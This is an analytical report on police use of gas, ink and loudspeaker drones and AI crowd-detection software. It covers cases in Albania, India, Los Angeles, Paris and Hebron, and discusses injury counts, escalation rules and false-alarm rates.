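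*Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (Burimi, 2026), an opinion piece, claims that Albania was the first country in Europe to use tear-gas drones. Sula claims only that the Albanian police had not used them before. The European claim may be true, but proving it would mean ruling out earlier use by every other police force in Europe, and police don't always disclose when they use such drones.

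### What the injury counts cover

The reported number of injured people rose quickly. A Koha Jonë headline on the evening of 28 November gave 19, while *Нови антивладини протести у Тирани, сукоби демонстраната и полиције, повређено 35 особа* (2026), in the Serbian newspaper Politika, gave 35 the same day. UNN reported 61 the next day. On 30 November, *72 Verletzte! Eskalation bei Protesten in Albanien* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, gave 72 for the whole weekend.

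The last figure, 72, covers more than one protest, so it would be wrong to give it as the toll for 28 November or as the number of people hurt by drones. OBCT's *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026) describes two violent demonstrations that weekend, one for Independence Day and one for Liberation Day, and reports that one protester was in hospital in a critical condition.

The ombudsman's monitors also visited the city's trauma hospital. MCN TV's *Plumba gome dhe gaz në protestë* (2026) reports that four protesters there said rubber bullets had hit them. One said he was hit in the eye, and the monitors saw that his left eye was bruised and closed. Another said police had also struck him with a baton. A third said someone had shot him in the forehead with a gas cartridge from close range, and his head was bandaged over a stitched wound. Six journalists were also hurt at the protest.

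A shot from close range points to an officer with a launcher, not a drone. The monitors described no injuries that were clearly caused by a drone. Drones may still have hurt people, since many people injured at protests never go to hospital.

### The ombudsman's questions

Albania's ombudsman, called the People's Advocate, wrote to the Tirana police the day after the protest. According to MCN TV, the letter told police to preserve all their recordings, including radio traffic and footage from body cameras, vehicles and drones. It also asked them to explain:

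- who ordered the use of force, including the operational plan and the chain of command
- what police used and under which rules, covering rubber bullets, gas cartridges, gas dropped by drones and water cannon, with the time, place, order and warning for each
- the minimum firing distance and the parts of the body at which officers may aim
- how police protected journalists and injured people, how journalists came to be hurt, whether officers had turned water cannon on the media area, and whether ambulances could get through
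- how the public can identify individual officers

The ombudsman's questions cover most of a specification. The order and chain of command would identify who made the decision, the rules should contain the trigger and the permitted actions, and the questions about distance and body parts concern the target. The ombudsman did not ask directly what the police were trying to achieve, but that should be in the operational plan.

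Drones could make some of these questions easier to answer. A drone can log the time and position of every release and film what was underneath, whereas nobody may remember exactly where an officer threw a grenade. Somebody still has to write down the reason for the order and the wording of any warning, or investigators might know precisely where the gas fell but not why it was used.

Recordings from the scene could also test Gazeta Shqip's report that police gave no warning, because a warning that nobody could hear over the crowd might have led to the same report.

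Albania's ombudsman, the People's Advocate, had raised the subject of tear gas eight months earlier. Its *Preliminary Report Of The People's Advocate On The Development Of The Protest* (2026) followed an opposition march in March at which police detained at least 12 adults. The report's title refers to a "lack of protocols" in the use of tear gas, but the published summary only asks police to be transparent about the protocols they use for escalating force and for dispersing crowds with gas or water. The police may have had no protocols, or may have had some that they would not show. Either way, the public had no protocols against which to check officers' conduct.

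In early December, the press had not reported any police reply to the November letter. The ombudsman has promised to publish the reply or announce that none came. A months-long investigation into protest policing also covers the events of 28 November, and the ombudsman's report is due in parliament in December 2026.

### The specification in each case

Neither the Israeli military nor the Albanian police have published the rules for their gas drones, as far as these accounts show. Some of the rules can be guessed from what the drones did, and these guesses are marked "probably" in this table.

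| Part | Gaza, 2018 | Tirana, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Probably to keep people away from the border | Probably to protect government buildings, and later to clear the square |
| Trigger | Unknown, but gas fell on people who were not protesting | Unknown, though protesters had thrown rocks and Molotov cocktails |
| Target | Whoever was below, peaceful or violent | The crowd in Skanderbeg Square |
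| Permitted actions | Film, and release one capsule or several | Release gas, and probably film |
| Decider | Probably the operator or a commander | Probably the operator or a commander |

The goal in Tirana is the hardest of these to guess. Gas used near the prime minister's offices could have been meant to protect the building. But by 17:00 the protesters had withdrawn to the square, so gas used there looks more like an attempt to make them leave altogether. It could also have been a response to violence in the square that isn't in the reports.

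An empty square is a weak proxy for public safety. 24 Orë's *Protestuesit zhvendosen drejt Bashkisë së Tiranës, policia ndërhyn me gaz lotsjellës* (2026) reports that protesters who had regrouped in the square then went to the city hall, where some attacked the windows. Software that counted people in the square would have recorded an improvement as they left. The reports don't show whether the gas drove them to the city hall or they would have gone anyway.

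There is a little more evidence about what led police to use tear gas in general. Koha Jonë's *Tensione te Drejtoria e Policisë, protestuesit bllokojnë rrugën. Hidhet gazlotsjellës* (2026) reports that officers stepped in and used tear gas again on 30 November because people had blocked the road outside police headquarters. If the blocked road was enough to prompt this, the threshold for using gas was low.

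### Distance and its costs

Police have a serious argument for using drones. 24 Orë's *Kemi efektivë ke kafkë të çarë e këmbë të thyer!* (2026) reports that the answer to Kapri's criticism at the 9 November hearing included a reminder that officers had suffered a cracked skull and a broken leg. An officer flying a drone from behind a building is much safer from rocks and Molotov cocktails than one holding a shield. Officers who don't charge into the crowd also can't hit bystanders with batons, as police did in Albufeira in 2004. And a drone can reach people throwing things from the back of a crowd without police pushing through everyone in front.

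It is unknown whether drones reduce clashes in practice. In Tirana, police used them together with water cannon and gas from the ground, and the disorder continued. It might have been worse without the drones, or the drones might have angered people and prolonged it.

The claim that a drone can reach the right people also has limits. Suppose an operator sees a man throw a rock and releases a capsule from 30 metres directly above him. Ignoring air resistance, the capsule takes about two and a half seconds to fall. If the man runs at five metres a second, he will be about 12 metres away when it lands, and somebody else may be standing where he was. The capsule will land at nearly 90 kilometres an hour, which is why INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights worry about capsules hitting people on the head or in the eyes.

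Better tracking software could shorten the delay before a drone releases tear gas, but the gas would still spread. An operator can target part of a crowd, which is better than gassing all of it, but can't gas only one person. An officer on foot can sometimes arrest that person instead.

Distance also makes it harder to warn people properly. A drone can carry a loudspeaker, and the Indian state of Haryana's drones are meant to warn a crowd before gassing it. But unlike a recorded announcement, an officer standing in front of people can see whether they have heard, answer questions about which way to go, and wait if a parent with a pushchair needs another minute. Police could keep officers near the crowd to give the warning and check the exits, and use the drone only to release the gas, but those officers would be within range of the rocks again.

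For these reasons, the argument from distance is fairly strong when a small group is throwing Molotov cocktails at a building and nobody else is close by, but weak when a square is full of people after dark. There, the operator can't tell who did what, and most of those who breathe the gas will have done nothing violent.

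## Haryana's drones: warn, mark, then gas

Police in Haryana, a state in northern India next to Delhi, have told the public more about how they plan to use gas drones than the authorities in Gaza or Tirana did. On 30 August 2025, they demonstrated a "contactless" system on the parade ground of their academy at Madhuban. The drones carry loudspeakers, cameras, indelible ink and tear-gas shells. They first warn a crowd, then spray people with ink so that police can identify them later, and then drop gas.

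The state's police chief, Shatrujeet Kapur, said the main reasons for the system were to handle mass protests with few officers and to spare police direct confrontation, according to The Tribune's *Police to deploy drones to manage large-scale protests*. Older methods often meant a lathi charge, in which officers hit people with long sticks. Kapur compared the drones to the Indian Air Force destroying enemy bases without crossing the border, which is a strange model for policing a protest. But The Week's *Haryana Police presents live demo of 'drone-based contactless' law and order management* (2025) reports that he also called for limited and proportionate force, because protesters are the country's own citizens.

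A state-backed company, Drone Imaging and Information Service of Haryana Limited (DRIISHYA), supports the project. CSIS's *Haryana launches the Drone Imaging and Information Service of Haryana Limited (DRIISHYA)* (2023) lists the company's purposes as surveying infrastructure projects, monitoring crops and watching sensitive areas. DRIISHYA had trained 23 police officers to fly the new drones by the time of the demonstration, and it also teaches farmers to fly drones over their fields.

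### The farmers' march of February 2024

Farmers were the first people police in Haryana gassed from the air. On 13 February 2024, thousands of them set out for Delhi to demand debt relief and a legally guaranteed minimum price for their crops. Police stopped them with barricades at Shambhu, on the Punjab-Haryana border. When farmers tried to break through, security forces fired gas from the ground and dropped it from drones. Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024) reports that police said they used gas because people were throwing stones. Scroll's *Farmers protest isn't the only target of drones* cites an official who said drones could deliver gas shells further than gas guns could.

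In *Day of drama as farmers meet resistance at Haryana border*, Nagpal and Rahar (2024) counted at least 110 injured farmers at the Shambhu and Khanauri crossings. Middle East Eye's *Learnt from Israel, Indian forces deploy drones against protesting farmers* puts the number in the hundreds and reports that pellets permanently blinded three people. Neither count separates injuries caused by drones from those caused by pellets, batons or gas guns. In *If we are not safe in our own state*, published by the People's Archive of Rural India, a friend of the student Davinder Singh Bhangu says a rubber pellet hit Bhangu in the eye while their group was standing peacefully. When the friends tried to pick Bhangu up, police fired three or four gas shells at them.

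The government of Punjab objected to the drones. Farmers said that one dropped several canisters on them while they were well inside Punjab, and Showkat Ahmed Parray, a senior Punjab official, wrote to Haryana asking it to keep the drone out. Parray said that Haryana then restricted the drone's movement. Haryana's home minister, Anil Vij, criticised the objection, saying in The Tribune's *Haryana hits back after Punjab objects to use of drones* that this was a state border, not an international one.

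Vij's reply doesn't address the more serious problem. If the farmers were well inside Punjab, they were not breaking through Haryana's barricades when they were gassed. They had either not reached the barricades or had already moved back. A limit on where a drone may fly is easy to program, but here it seems to have come only after a complaint.

The farmers flew kites to tangle the drones in string, covered themselves with wet sacks and used makeshift fans to blow the gas back towards the police. One farmer told The Tribune that the kites had worked, and a 17-year-old in People's Archive of Rural India's *I feel imprisoned at Shambhu border* described using them to bring drones down. Others used slingshots, according to *India Clamps Down on Dissent with Drones* (Chandran, 2024). A drone carrying gas shells is also dangerous if it falls into a crowd, so a specification needs to define when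 the aircraft should turn back.

Middle East Eye traces Haryana's drones to a visit state officials made to Israel in May 2018, during the Gaza border protests. The officials said they wanted to replicate Israeli methods, and the state founded DRIISHYA three years later. But the specific plan they announced was for a databank of suspects' faces and voices. The visit may well have inspired the gas drones, but the evidence is circumstantial.

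### Since the demonstration

As of early December 2026, no news report had described Haryana police using the ink, or the full three-step sequence, on a real protest, although they had opportunities. *Haryana farmers block NH-44, clash with police over early paddy procurement* (Bajwa, 2026) describes hundreds of farmers trying to cross police barricades at Shahabad that September. Some broke through and blocked a national highway. Police used water cannon, then fired tear-gas shells when the farmers refused to move. The report mentions neither drones nor ink.

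A month earlier, police in the town of Hansi had lathi-charged protesters who were trying to reach an Independence Day ceremony. Protesters allegedly threw stones, and the injured included the local police chief, according to The Pioneer's *Farmers clash with police over Haryana murder* (2026). Kapur had said drones would avoid this kind of confrontation. Police most likely left at least the ink-marking part of the system unused, because reporters would probably have noticed a crowd covered in ink, even if they missed a drone.

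The drones don't seem to have replaced many officers yet either. For a religious procession in Nuh in August 2026, police planned to use 1,900 officers, 28 checkpoints and five drones, according to the Hindi newspaper Punjab Kesari. Those drones were for surveillance, so the operation did not test the contactless system.

### The three steps as a specification

Police have described their new procedure to reporters but do not appear to have published its text, which may contain conditions that nobody has reported. The Tribune's two accounts of the demonstration, the second of them an explainer called *Smart policing in Haryana, cops adopt drones to control crowd*, give these conditions for each step:

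| Step | What leads to it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A large protest, with no further condition | Anyone who can hear it |
| Ink | "If needed", or if people "refuse to disperse" | Anyone under the spray |
| Gas | "If required", or "in extreme situations" | Anyone the gas reaches |

The conditions for the first two steps don't include violence. As reported, the drone could warn a peaceful rally for being large, then mark people with ink for staying, which is what protesters at a sit-in set out to do.

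The warning also seems to let people comply only by leaving. Haryana police gave a better order at Shambhu in July 2026, when they told farmers to stay 100 metres from the barricades, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran. Farmers could obey that order and still protest. A drone could also measure that distance fairly well, but it can't distinguish someone who is refusing to disperse from someone who just hasn't left yet.

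People have to hear a warning before they can refuse to obey it. Tejvir Singh, a farmer at Shambhu in 2024, told Scroll that the crowd was too noisy for anyone to hear the drone, and that people noticed it only when someone pointed out that the shells were coming from above. A loudspeaker is louder than a rotor, but a system that logs "warning given" whenever it plays a recording would count everyone who didn't hear it as refusing. It would be safer to have someone at the back of the crowd confirm that the message was audible.

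There is a reasonable argument for the ink. Being sprayed is much less harmful than being hit with a stick, provided the ink is safe for eyes and skin, and police could wait to make arrests until everyone has calmed down. But the ink marks everyone in the sprayed area, whatever they did there. If it lands on the twenty stone-throwers in the square and eighty people around them, only one in five marked people has thrown anything. Police would still need video to identify the stone-throwers, and anyone who threw a stone and left before the spraying would not be marked.

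A mark could have serious consequences even for someone who did nothing. Chandran reports that in 2024 a police official said protesters whom cameras had linked to violence would lose their passports and visas. A farmer told Middle East Eye that many injured young men had refused treatment because they feared the authorities would pick them up at hospitals. Someone with ink on their face would have even more reason to avoid hospitals.

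The two conditions for gas could set very different thresholds. "Extreme situations" could mean that someone's life is in danger, while "if required" could mean that people are still there after the ink. A commander might treat these as the same rule, but a programmer would have to choose between them. Police at Shahabad fired gas when farmers would not move, which suggests the lower threshold. Amnesty International's *India right to peaceful protest under threat due to mounting restrictions* (2024) sets a much higher one, allowing gas only as a last resort against generalised violence, after a risk assessment, a spoken warning and a chance to leave. Amnesty also opposes dropping gas from drones.

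Officers fly the drones, and no report suggests that software will decide when to spray or gas. But Sibash Kabiraj, Panchkula's police commissioner, told reporters that the system would use artificial intelligence and that police would be able to identify "sensitive situations" in time to act. Even if the software only flags a gathering as sensitive, that could prompt the first warning. In the reported sequence, what happens after the warning depends mostly on whether people leave, and much less on whether the software was right.

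### No way back down

Each reported step in Haryana's sequence leads to a stronger one. The Portuguese police at the 2004 football championship also had escalating levels of response, four in all, but they were meant to return to the first once they had dealt with a problem. Haryana's sequence, as reported, doesn't tell the drone to cancel the warning, put the gas away or leave if the stone-throwing stops and the crowd stays.

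The ink makes this worse, because the marking cannot be undone. After the spraying, a person who leaves can still avoid the gas but not the mark, and someone who expects to lose a passport anyway may stay with the others who are marked. Police would also give the stone-throwers and the people around them a common grievance, which in the social identity model is how crowds unite against the police.

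People who want to obey but can't leave are an even bigger problem. Suppose the drone orders all thousand people out of the square, and the only open street lets out 60 people a minute. After ten minutes, 600 have left, the 20 stone-throwers have stayed on purpose, and the other 380 are still queueing for the exit. If the software treats everyone still there as refusing, it will ink all 400, even though 95% of them are trying to obey.

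The minimum wait is roughly N/r, where N is the number of people who need to leave and r is the number who can get out each minute. For the 980 people who want to go, that is just over 16 minutes, and longer if anyone falls or the exit narrows. The countdown should stop if the exit closes. At Shambhu, farmers had come in long lines of tractors, which can't turn round quickly on a blocked road.

Some people, such as someone with a broken ankle and the friend holding them up, can't leave however long the police wait. The reported procedure includes no instructions for them. It could designate a waiting area, such as one side of the square, where ink and gas are forbidden, and include a phone number for anyone who is stuck. Stone-throwers might use the safe area too, but officers could then deal with them individually.

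Police might object that stepping down when a crowd calms would make their threats less believable. If the drone left whenever people stopped throwing stones, they could pause for a minute and start again. This is a fair point, but police could step down more slowly than they step up. They might, for example, move back a little after five quiet minutes and send the drone away after fifteen. The crowd would then have something to gain from staying calm, and those who wanted calm could use that to persuade the others.

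### The same aircraft with different instructions

Dialogue officers, such as Sweden's, could use most of the same equipment:

| Equipment | Reported use in Haryana | Use in dialogue policing |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | Warn the crowd | Say which streets are open, what police will do next and where to find an officer |
| Camera | Watch the crowd | Check exits, spot crushing and find injured people |
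| Live video link | Send pictures to police | Help a commander decide when to open a street or pull officers back |
| Ink | Mark people for later identification | None |
| Gas shells | Disperse the crowd | None, or a separate last resort that the dialogue team does not control |

The camera and loudspeaker would work equally well under either set of instructions. Two-way communication is harder because the drone's rotors would drown out anyone shouting up at it. The drone would have to direct people to a phone line or a nearby officer, and someone would have to answer. A commander would also have to agree to pull officers back before the drone could announce it. This takes staff, so a force that buys drones mainly to reduce the number of officers needed will find it hard to use them for dialogue.

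Protesters would also find it hard to trust a drone's directions. When farmers at Shambhu first noticed the drones, they assumed the aircraft were filming them for identification. Police had announced this use five days earlier. If a drone carrying ink and gas told the same farmers which road was open, they might reasonably suspect a trap. A separate, unarmed drone would be easier to believe, though it would still have a camera.

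Haryana officials already use meetings with protesters to de-escalate, an option the drone sequence lacks. In July 2026, police stopped about a thousand farmers at Shambhu with barricades and kept water cannon ready. The state's agriculture minister then came to meet them and accepted their written demands, according to The Hitavada's *Punjab farmers head to Delhi for Kisan Mahapanchayat* (2026). At Khanauri in August, several rounds of talks with local officials failed, but the farmers called off their sit-in once the central government offered them a meeting, as Bajwa (2026) reports in *Punjab farmers call off Khanauri sit-in after Centre invites them*.

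These were political negotiations, not dialogue policing, and they don't always work. At Shahabad, the farmers' leader talked with a local official for an hour and a half before the march on the highway. The talks failed, and police used water cannon and gas to reopen the road. The farmers then began a sit-in on a different road.

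## Los Angeles and Paris: drones and cameras that watch and address crowds

Police in Los Angeles and Paris fly drones over protests too, but news reports describe them as carrying only cameras, lights and loudspeakers. Such a drone still affects how police treat a crowd, because commanders send officers to the places and people it shows them.

### Emergency drones over protests

On 16 July 2025, the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began a trial called "Drone as First Responder". When someone calls the emergency number, police can send a drone ahead of the officers to give them some idea of what they will find. LAPD's public web page, *Drone as First Responder*, gives the mission as protecting the lives of citizens and first responders. The aims include faster responses, safer officers and better evidence for prosecutions. According to the page, the drones answer emergency calls and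 requests from officers at the scene, and do not patrol. The department made the scheme permanent on 13 August 2026.

The listed aims do not mention protests. But John Wiseman, a software engineer who studies flight data, found that police had sent the drones to at least two, according to The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest*. Police launched drones at least 31 times over a protest against deportation raids on 31 January 2026, and 32 times over a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration on 28 March. On 28 March, drones began circling at 2 p.m. and flights continued until 9 p.m. Nine of the 32 flights began before police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5:30 p.m.

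The nine early flights are the main evidence that police were watching lawful protesters, but some of them may have been responses to violence. The LAPD's *Chief of Police Statement* (2026) describes people breaking up a concrete bollard outside a federal detention centre and throwing the pieces at federal agents. Federal authorities gave several dispersal orders before asking the LAPD for help. The drones spent long periods over the same centre. The statement doesn't give a time for the first violence, so it can't explain why a drone was there at 2 p.m.

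Two police officers have explained the flights differently. Lieutenant Matthew Jacobs told The Intercept that when police send drones to a protest, "99 percent of the time" it is because the commander has reported a crime in progress, though sometimes the department only wants to see how big the crowd is. Detective Michael Hackman, who manages the drone programme, told the city's police commission that flights over peaceful protests were for "crowd awareness, crowd behavior assessments and crowd size assessments", according to LAist's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds during protests*. He linked one of the March flights to a report of someone possibly throwing objects. If assessing peaceful crowds is routine, Jacobs's 99% is hard to believe. Neither officer explained which behaviour police look for in these assessments.

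The use of drones at the protests should not have been a complete surprise. When the commission discussed the trial in June 2025, officials said that drones might monitor protests for safety but would not track lawful demonstrators (DroneXL, 2025). The two protests accounted for only about 2% of the more than 3,000 missions the department flew in the first four months of 2026.

### When a protester becomes a suspect

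LAPD policy forbids officers to record protests with drones "for the purpose of identifying participants not engaged in unlawful conduct". Jacobs similarly said police record only when a crime is occurring. Otherwise, the pilots and officers on the ground only watch the live video. Police keep any recording indefinitely.

This protects people much less after police order a crowd to leave, because staying then becomes a crime, and the police decide when to give that order. The department says it arrested 72 people on 28 March, 71 for failing to disperse and one for carrying a dagger. (The Intercept reports 75 arrests, 74 for failing to disperse.) From 5:30 p.m., the policy's wording seems to let police record and identify almost anyone still in the area, including someone who had stood quietly with a placard all afternoon.

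Hackman compared the drones to the lookouts and helicopters that police have long used to watch crowds. The comparison is fair for one drone circling a square, but less so for a fleet. The Intercept reports that the manufacturer, Skydio, claims its X10 drone can identify a person from more than 2,500 feet away. In 2025, Skydio's chief executive showed two officers operating eight drones while software automatically followed people of interest, which a helicopter crew can't do. CBS News' *LAPD receives $2.1 million donation to expand drone program* reports that the LAPD has also proposed 23 docking stations around the city, which would make it easier to send a drone to any gathering.

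Some speakers at the commission feared that police footage could help federal agents find immigrants. In *Texas DPS Drone Missions over Protests Focused on Public Safety, Not Surveillance* (Magill, 2025), Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warns that police can run any footage through facial recognition later, and that being watched can discourage people from protesting. In July 2025, five US senators complained that the Department of Homeland Security had flown at least two large Predator drones over protests in Los Angeles and published the footage online. There is no evidence that the LAPD has done anything similar, but a police promise about why they film doesn't limit how others use the footage.

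### Do the drones make protests safer?

The LAPD says the trial had "a positive impact on public safety". As evidence, officials gave the commission mainly flight totals and an estimate that drones could handle about 10% of all calls. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns emergency calls, where drone footage might show that a reported gun is an umbrella. It is not evidence of whether drones reduce injuries at protests.

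No published evaluation appears to measure that. The closest evidence is a set of records from the Texas Department of Public Safety, which flew 16 drone missions connected with the No Kings protests of 18 October 2025. Magill reports that the flights led to no arrests and that one helped locate a person with heat stroke at the state capitol. Finding that person was a benefit under any of the four policing models. We can learn little from the lack of arrests, because the protests might have been just as quiet without the drones.

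A proper test would compare protests with drones to similar protests without them. A city could list the protests for which a drone seems useful but not essential, and choose at random which of them get one, so that police expectations of trouble would not distort the comparison. Researchers would then count injuries to protesters and officers, uses of gas and batons, and officers deployed. Violence is rare, so a clear result on injuries might take hundreds of protests. The effect on the number of officers, one of the main savings police expect, would show up sooner.

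### A loudspeaker over Place de la Nation

On 5 November 2026, France's largest unions held protests over pay and prices, and the interior ministry counted 600,000 people across the country. The Paris march ended at Place de la Nation. The newspaper *Le Parisien* reported that police would fly drones with powerful loudspeakers there for the first time. According to RT's *В Париже полицейские дроны оснастили громкоговорителями для оповещения толпы* (2026), which relayed the story, the drones also had infrared equipment and a flashing light. Police had recorded the messages in advance and hoped they would work better than ordinary loudspeakers and repeated warnings from officers. Говорит Москва's *Le Parisien* (2026), another Russian summary, adds that the drones were meant to tell people to leave once the demonstration had officially ended.

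That evening, a correspondent for RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, heard a woman's voice from one of the drones announce that the demonstration was over and ask people to leave the square, according to the agency's *В Париже полиция с помощью дронов призывает демонстрантов покинуть площадь Нации* (2026). Russian state media have an interest in making French policing look harsh, but this detail matches the plan that *Le Parisien* had described.

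The official end of the event, not violence, reportedly triggered the message. It went equally to people who had fought the police and people rolling up their banners. A recording does have advantages over a tired officer with a megaphone. It is clear, it can reach the back of a crowd, and a court can check the exact wording afterwards. But RIA Novosti reports that officers had hit some marchers with batons and thrown sound grenades towards the crowd earlier that day, so some listeners may have taken a polite request as a threat. None of these accounts describes how the crowd responded, so it is unknown whether the drones worked as well as police hoped.

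Once police have loudspeaker drones, they can use them for much smaller matters. Istanbul police have used them in all 39 of the city's districts for about a year, according to Bianet's *Turkish police deploy loudspeaker-equipped drones to disperse public drinkers* (2026). In August, police used one to flash siren lights at people on a street and order anyone drinking alcohol to "leave the area immediately".

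French police need permission to film a protest from the air. For demonstrations in the western town of Niort on the same day as the Paris march, they requested two drone cameras. The prefect, who represents the central government in the area, allowed only one to operate at a time, from 9 a.m. until 3 a.m. the next day, as E.Niort's *Drone à Niort le 5 novembre* (2026) reports. The published order shows who made the decision and what the limits were, which is more than protesters in Los Angeles were told. But the area covered much of the town, and the prefect published the order only the day before.

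### France's trial of algorithmic video

Cameras produce far more video than people can watch. CNCDH (2024), an opinion by France's national human rights commission, describes this as the main argument for software that scans the pictures in real time and alerts an operator to suspicious events defined in advance. A law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics allowed police and transport operators to try such software on images from fixed cameras and drones. A government decree that August listed eight events it could look for:

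- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going against the usual direction of travel
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a sudden crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- a fire

The law limits the trial to sports, leisure and cultural events, so police may not use it to monitor a political march. It also bans facial recognition. The list is still relevant to protests because it is an official attempt to specify what a camera should detect in a crowd.

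The official evaluation committee, chaired by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, reported uneven results in January 2025. The software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas or going the wrong way, but poor at recognising abandoned objects. It also had trouble counting people in dense crowds, which would matter a great deal at a protest. Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025), in *Rapport d'information*, reviewed the same trial for the Senate. According to a Senate summary, the results were too limited and patchy to justify either keeping or abandoning the software. One deputy later told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that all the feedback pointed to too little preparation time.

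Parliament has kept the trial going anyway. The first period ended on 31 March 2025. That December, a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics proposed extending the trial by two years, and the Assemblée nationale's law committee rejected *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), which would have deleted the extension. In May 2026, the Senate debated extending the trial further and widening its scope (Sénat, *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates*, 2026). After the article on the trial had dropped out of that bill, deputies in the Assemblée nationale proposed restoring it and moving the end date from 2027 to 31 December 2030. The trial can run until 2027, or until the end of 2030 if the later extension survived the final vote.

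Opponents also object to who writes the software. In a debate in the Assemblée nationale (2025), one deputy argued that private companies create the algorithms without real public control, which makes the policing of public order more subjective. The worry is reasonable for a category like "crowd movement". The decree names the category, but somebody at a company has to decide how many people must speed up, and by how much, before an operator gets an alert.

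The software is also difficult to challenge in court. Left-wing deputies in the Assemblée nationale cited a warning from France's Defender of Rights, an official watchdog, that people could not in practice go to an emergency judge to contest the orders authorising it. The deputies wanted prefects to publish each order at least a month in advance.

### What the software is told to notice

A detection system contains part of a policing model even if it never recommends force. Its designers choose which events deserve an alert, and police then tend to deal with what they are alerted to. The same alert can also lead to opposite responses, depending on whether officers take it as a sign of danger from the crowd or of danger to it:

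| Alert | Response to a threat | Response to a need |
|---|---|---|
| Too many people in one place | Push the crowd back | Open another street |
| People suddenly running | Block their way | Find out what they are running from |
| Someone going against the flow | Stop and question them | Check whether the exit ahead is closed |
| Someone on the ground | Clear them out of the way | Send a medic |
| A possible weapon | Move in to arrest | Zoom in, since it may be a flagpole |

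In France, density and crowd movement were on the list partly to prevent crushes. If the same alerts went to a riot squad, the safety tool would become a threat detector without any change to its code. An LAPD "crowd behavior assessment" could serve either purpose, so police would need to publish which behaviours it covers and how they respond to each one.

Categories such as "abnormal" movement are harder to inspect. Engineers typically train the software on hours of ordinary footage to predict the next few frames. The software then measures how far new footage differs from its prediction and sends an alert when the difference passes a threshold. It therefore flags whatever is unusual for a place, whether or not it is dangerous. In a well-known research dataset from the University of California, San Diego, the abnormal events include people cycling or skateboarding on a walkway. On a shopping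 street, the software would probably flag a sit-in and miss a pickpocket who moves like everyone else.

None of the eight French categories covers the conduct of the police. At the football riots in Albufeira in 2004, the most useful alert might have been that officers were hitting people who were walking away. A commander whose screen shows running fans but not the baton charge behind them may conclude that the crowd has turned violent. A model such as strategic incapacitation, which focuses on risk among protesters, would encourage this kind of one-sided list. Designers could make software detect batons and blocked exits as easily as thrown bottles.

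### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector raises many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. In the square with 1,000 people, 20 are throwing stones. If software classifies 95% of violent people and 95% of peaceful people correctly, it flags 19 of the 20 stone-throwers and 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. Only 19 of the 68 flags, or 28%, are correct.

In general, the share of flags that are correct is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of the crowd that is violent, *s* is the chance of flagging a violent person and *f* is the chance of flagging a peaceful one. With *s* at 95% and *f* at 5%, the result depends heavily on the crowd:

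| Violent people in a crowd of 1,000 | Violent people flagged | Peaceful people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2 | About 2 | About 50 | About 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

The last row matters most in practice because most protests are peaceful. A commander who sees fifty flags over a peaceful crowd may send in the riot squad, which could cause the first real violence of the day.

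The first row shows why a laboratory accuracy figure can mislead a buyer. Researchers often test violence detectors on collections in which about half of the clips are violent. RWF-2000, for example, has 2,000 five-second surveillance clips, split equally between violent and non-violent. A detector that is 95% accurate on such a test would be right about 95% of its flags there, but could still be wrong about most of its flags in the square. Neither the LAPD nor the French government has published an accuracy rate for detecting violence at protests, and violence in general was not among the French trial's eight categories. A force buying a detector would need the two error rates separately, measured at real protests by day and at night.

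Repeated checks make the problem worse. If the software checked everyone once a minute for an hour, and its errors were independent, about 95% of the peaceful people would get at least one false flag. Real errors aren't independent, so fewer people would be falsely flagged, but a few would be flagged repeatedly. Someone whose umbrella looks like a stick might get a flag every minute, and an operator might mistake sixty repeats of the same error for strong evidence.

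Police can reduce false flags by making the detector stricter. A stricter setting might flag only 12 of the 20 stone-throwers, but also only 1% of the peaceful people, or about 10, so more than half of the flags would be correct. Which setting is better depends on what happens to the people flagged. If an operator merely glances at a picture, 49 mistakes waste a few minutes. If a drone follows and films each person, 49 people lose some privacy. If officers arrest them, the same error rate is intolerable.

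A human check helps if the person checking has information the software lacks. If an operator dismisses 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 18 stone-throwers and 5 peaceful people remain flagged, so nearly four-fifths of these flags are correct. But an operator looking at the same blurred drone footage will probably make some of the same mistakes, while an officer standing twenty metres away can see that the apparent stick is an umbrella.

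## Computer-aimed launchers in Hebron and Axon's proposed Taser drone

Some systems help aim a weapon at people as well as flagging them on a screen. In 2022, the Israeli army put a computer-aimed launcher over a roadblock in the West Bank, and the American company Axon announced a drone that would fire a Taser at school shooters. Both left the decision to shoot to a person, but how much that person decides depends on what the software has already done.

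### The launcher over Shuhada Street

Palestinian demonstrators and Israeli soldiers have often clashed at the checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron. In September 2022, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that Israel had installed a remote-controlled launcher there, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). The launcher can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*.

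The Israeli company Smart Shooter made the Hebron launcher. The company's systems use AI image processing to follow and lock on to targets. With its rifle sights, a soldier locks on to a target and squeezes the trigger, and the computer delays the shot until it calculates that it will hit. It is unclear from the reports from Hebron whether the launcher works the same way, or whether a soldier or the software first marks someone as a target.

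The army said it was examining remote control of "approved measures of crowd dispersal", which did not include live fire. It later said the launcher would fire only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot. Two months later, however, Associated Press' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* reported launchers at two sites and listed tear gas among the munitions in use. The second site was the Al-Aroub refugee camp. According to Vumetric's *Israel sets robotic target-tracking turrets in the West Bank* (2022), residents told the AP that the weapons fired without warning and often covered hillsides in gas. The army may have widened the trial, or the two sites may have had different rules.

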